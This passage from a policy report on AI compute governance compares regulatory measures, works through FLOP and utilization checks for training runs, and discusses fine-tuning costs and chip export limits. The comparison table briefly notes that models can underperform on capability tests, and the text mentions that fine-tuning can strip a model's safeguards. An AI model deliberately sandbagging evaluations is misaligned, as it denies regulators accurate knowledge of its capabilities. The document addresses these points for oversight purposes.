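| Who saves memory | What they gain |
|---|---|
| Owner of a few accelerators | Can fine-tune much larger existing models |
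| Owner of many small clusters with slow links between them | Can pretrain a larger model; halving the bytes per parameter roughly doubled effective compute in the 10^25 FLOP example |
| Owner of chips with slow interconnects | Can divide the model in a way that needs less communication, as DeepSeek did |
| Owner of a large, well-connected cluster | Can sometimes use a faster configuration |

Memory-saving software lets someone with four H100s fine-tune a 122-billion-parameter model, but only if the model's developer has released the weights. The software therefore makes releasing a capable model more consequential, because more people can modify it.

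### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Known before training | Checkable by an outsider | Hard to game | Stable over time | Close to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Yes | Partly, from cloud and developer records | Fairly | No, methods improve | Weakly |
| Speed of chips and clusters | Yes | Yes, if the inspector can find the chips | Fairly | No, methods improve | Weakly |
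| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | Hardly | Depends on the test | Yes, if the reference stays fixed | Depends on the test |
| Memory and bandwidth | Yes | Yes for HBM, less so for host memory | Partly, because of offloading | No, software and chips change | Weakly, but better than speed for fine-tuning and running models |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | No, models can underperform | Partly, because tests go out of date | Most closely |

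Operation counts are easier to check in principle than in practice. According to Ansari's survey of hardware monitoring, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Cloud providers already record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing. But one provider's records don't cover work in a company's own data centre, or all of a run divided among several providers.

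Meters built into chips could fill that gap, but developing them would take between 18 months and four years, and deploying them widely would take another four. Even then, an inspector would need the developer's recomputation settings to calculate total compute under the EU's guidelines.

### Finding the largest pretraining runs

To find the largest pretraining runs, a regulator should count operations and then test the models above the threshold. Memory adds little at this scale, and developers know the planned operation count before they start. A regulator would have to collect:

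- before the run, the number of active parameters and training tokens, the number and type of chips, and the planned duration
- after the run, the chip-hours, number formats, utilization and recomputation settings
- the operations used for synthetic data and later training, if the law counts them
- billing records from the cloud provider, or power and chip records if the developer owns the data centre
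- the results of capability tests

Suppose a developer reports training a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. The cloud provider recorded 16,000 H100s in use for 30 days. At their peak 16-bit rate, those chips could have performed 4.1 × 10^25 operations, so the reported total implies a model FLOPs utilization of 35 percent, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's.

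If the records showed 60 days, utilization would be less than 18 percent. That could be a sign of undeclared training or of inefficient software, since Huawei's engineers reported 18.9 percent for one model before they improved their software. The inspector should ask for the run's logs before drawing a conclusion.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, because later training usually adds about 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest typical case they found. Those figures date from 2024, before reasoning models became common, so it is safer to collect compute figures for both pretraining and later training.

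A threshold could also move automatically, such as one set at one-tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. This works well for a rule meant to find the largest runs at any given time. Developers can't always know what their competitors have trained, so the regulator would have to publish the current figure, perhaps once a year.

### Watching fine-tuning on small machines

No hardware threshold works well for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 47 hours on one accelerator. At $1.80 per hour, that would cost about $84, though a machine with enough host memory would probably cost more. A threshold low enough to cover this job would also cover much ordinary research.

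A regulator can do more by testing models before developers release the weights. Heim and Koessler say thorough tests should include fine-tuning, because it can bring out capabilities that the original model doesn't show. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, so testers should measure what the model can do without them.

Memory calculations can help testers choose realistic conditions. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they should assume that anyone with one accelerator and 1.5 TB of host memory can retrain the whole model, and that LoRA needs far less memory. The regulator would have to collect:

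- the model's size, number format and planned release date
- test results before and after fine-tuning, with and without safeguards
- the cheapest machine on which the testers could do the fine-tuning, and the software they used
- reports of harmful modified versions from cloud providers and websites that host models

Testers should retest models already in circulation when new software greatly reduces the hardware that training needs. Nobody can withdraw those models, but testers could use the results to warn hospitals, software companies and others who may need to protect themselves.

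### Limiting exports

An exporter has to know whether a chip needs a licence before shipping it, so export rules have to use specifications. Which ones matter depends on what the government wants to prevent. The H20 shows how much the answer can vary:

| Property | Total for 10,000 H20s | Number of H100s with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.48 × 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,500 |
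| Memory bandwidth | 40,000 TB/s | about 11,900 |
| Memory capacity | 960 TB | 12,000 |

The shipment is equivalent to about 1,500 H100s for pretraining and nearly 12,000 for generating text for a few users at a time, where bandwidth limits the speed. A government that wants to restrict both uses needs separate limits on total arithmetic and total bandwidth. Memory capacity matters less because software can replace much of it.

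Gupta and Reddie argue that export limits change with commercial and diplomatic pressure when governments haven't defined the danger they want to prevent. They cite the US decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s in return for a share of the revenue. A government can make such decisions easier to judge by stating a goal and deriving the limit from it.

Suppose the goal is to prevent a foreign company from training a model with 10^25 FLOP within a year. At 40 percent utilization, that training run would require a rated 16-bit speed of about 793,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is a TPP of 12.7 million. The US limit on remote access, a TPP of 12 million, would allow about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. It therefore nearly matches this goal, though BIS may or may not have set it for that reason.

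The same limit would be much looser for running models. If it applied to H20s, a company could use about 5,070 of them, which together would match 758 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 6,050 in memory bandwidth.

For either goal, the licensing agency would have to collect each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and memory capacity, along with the number of chips each buyer already has, where they are and who uses them remotely.

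The agency would also need to revise the limit as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to 4 million after one year to keep the same capability out of reach. A lower limit can still restrict remote access to existing data centres, but it can't recover chips a buyer has already received.
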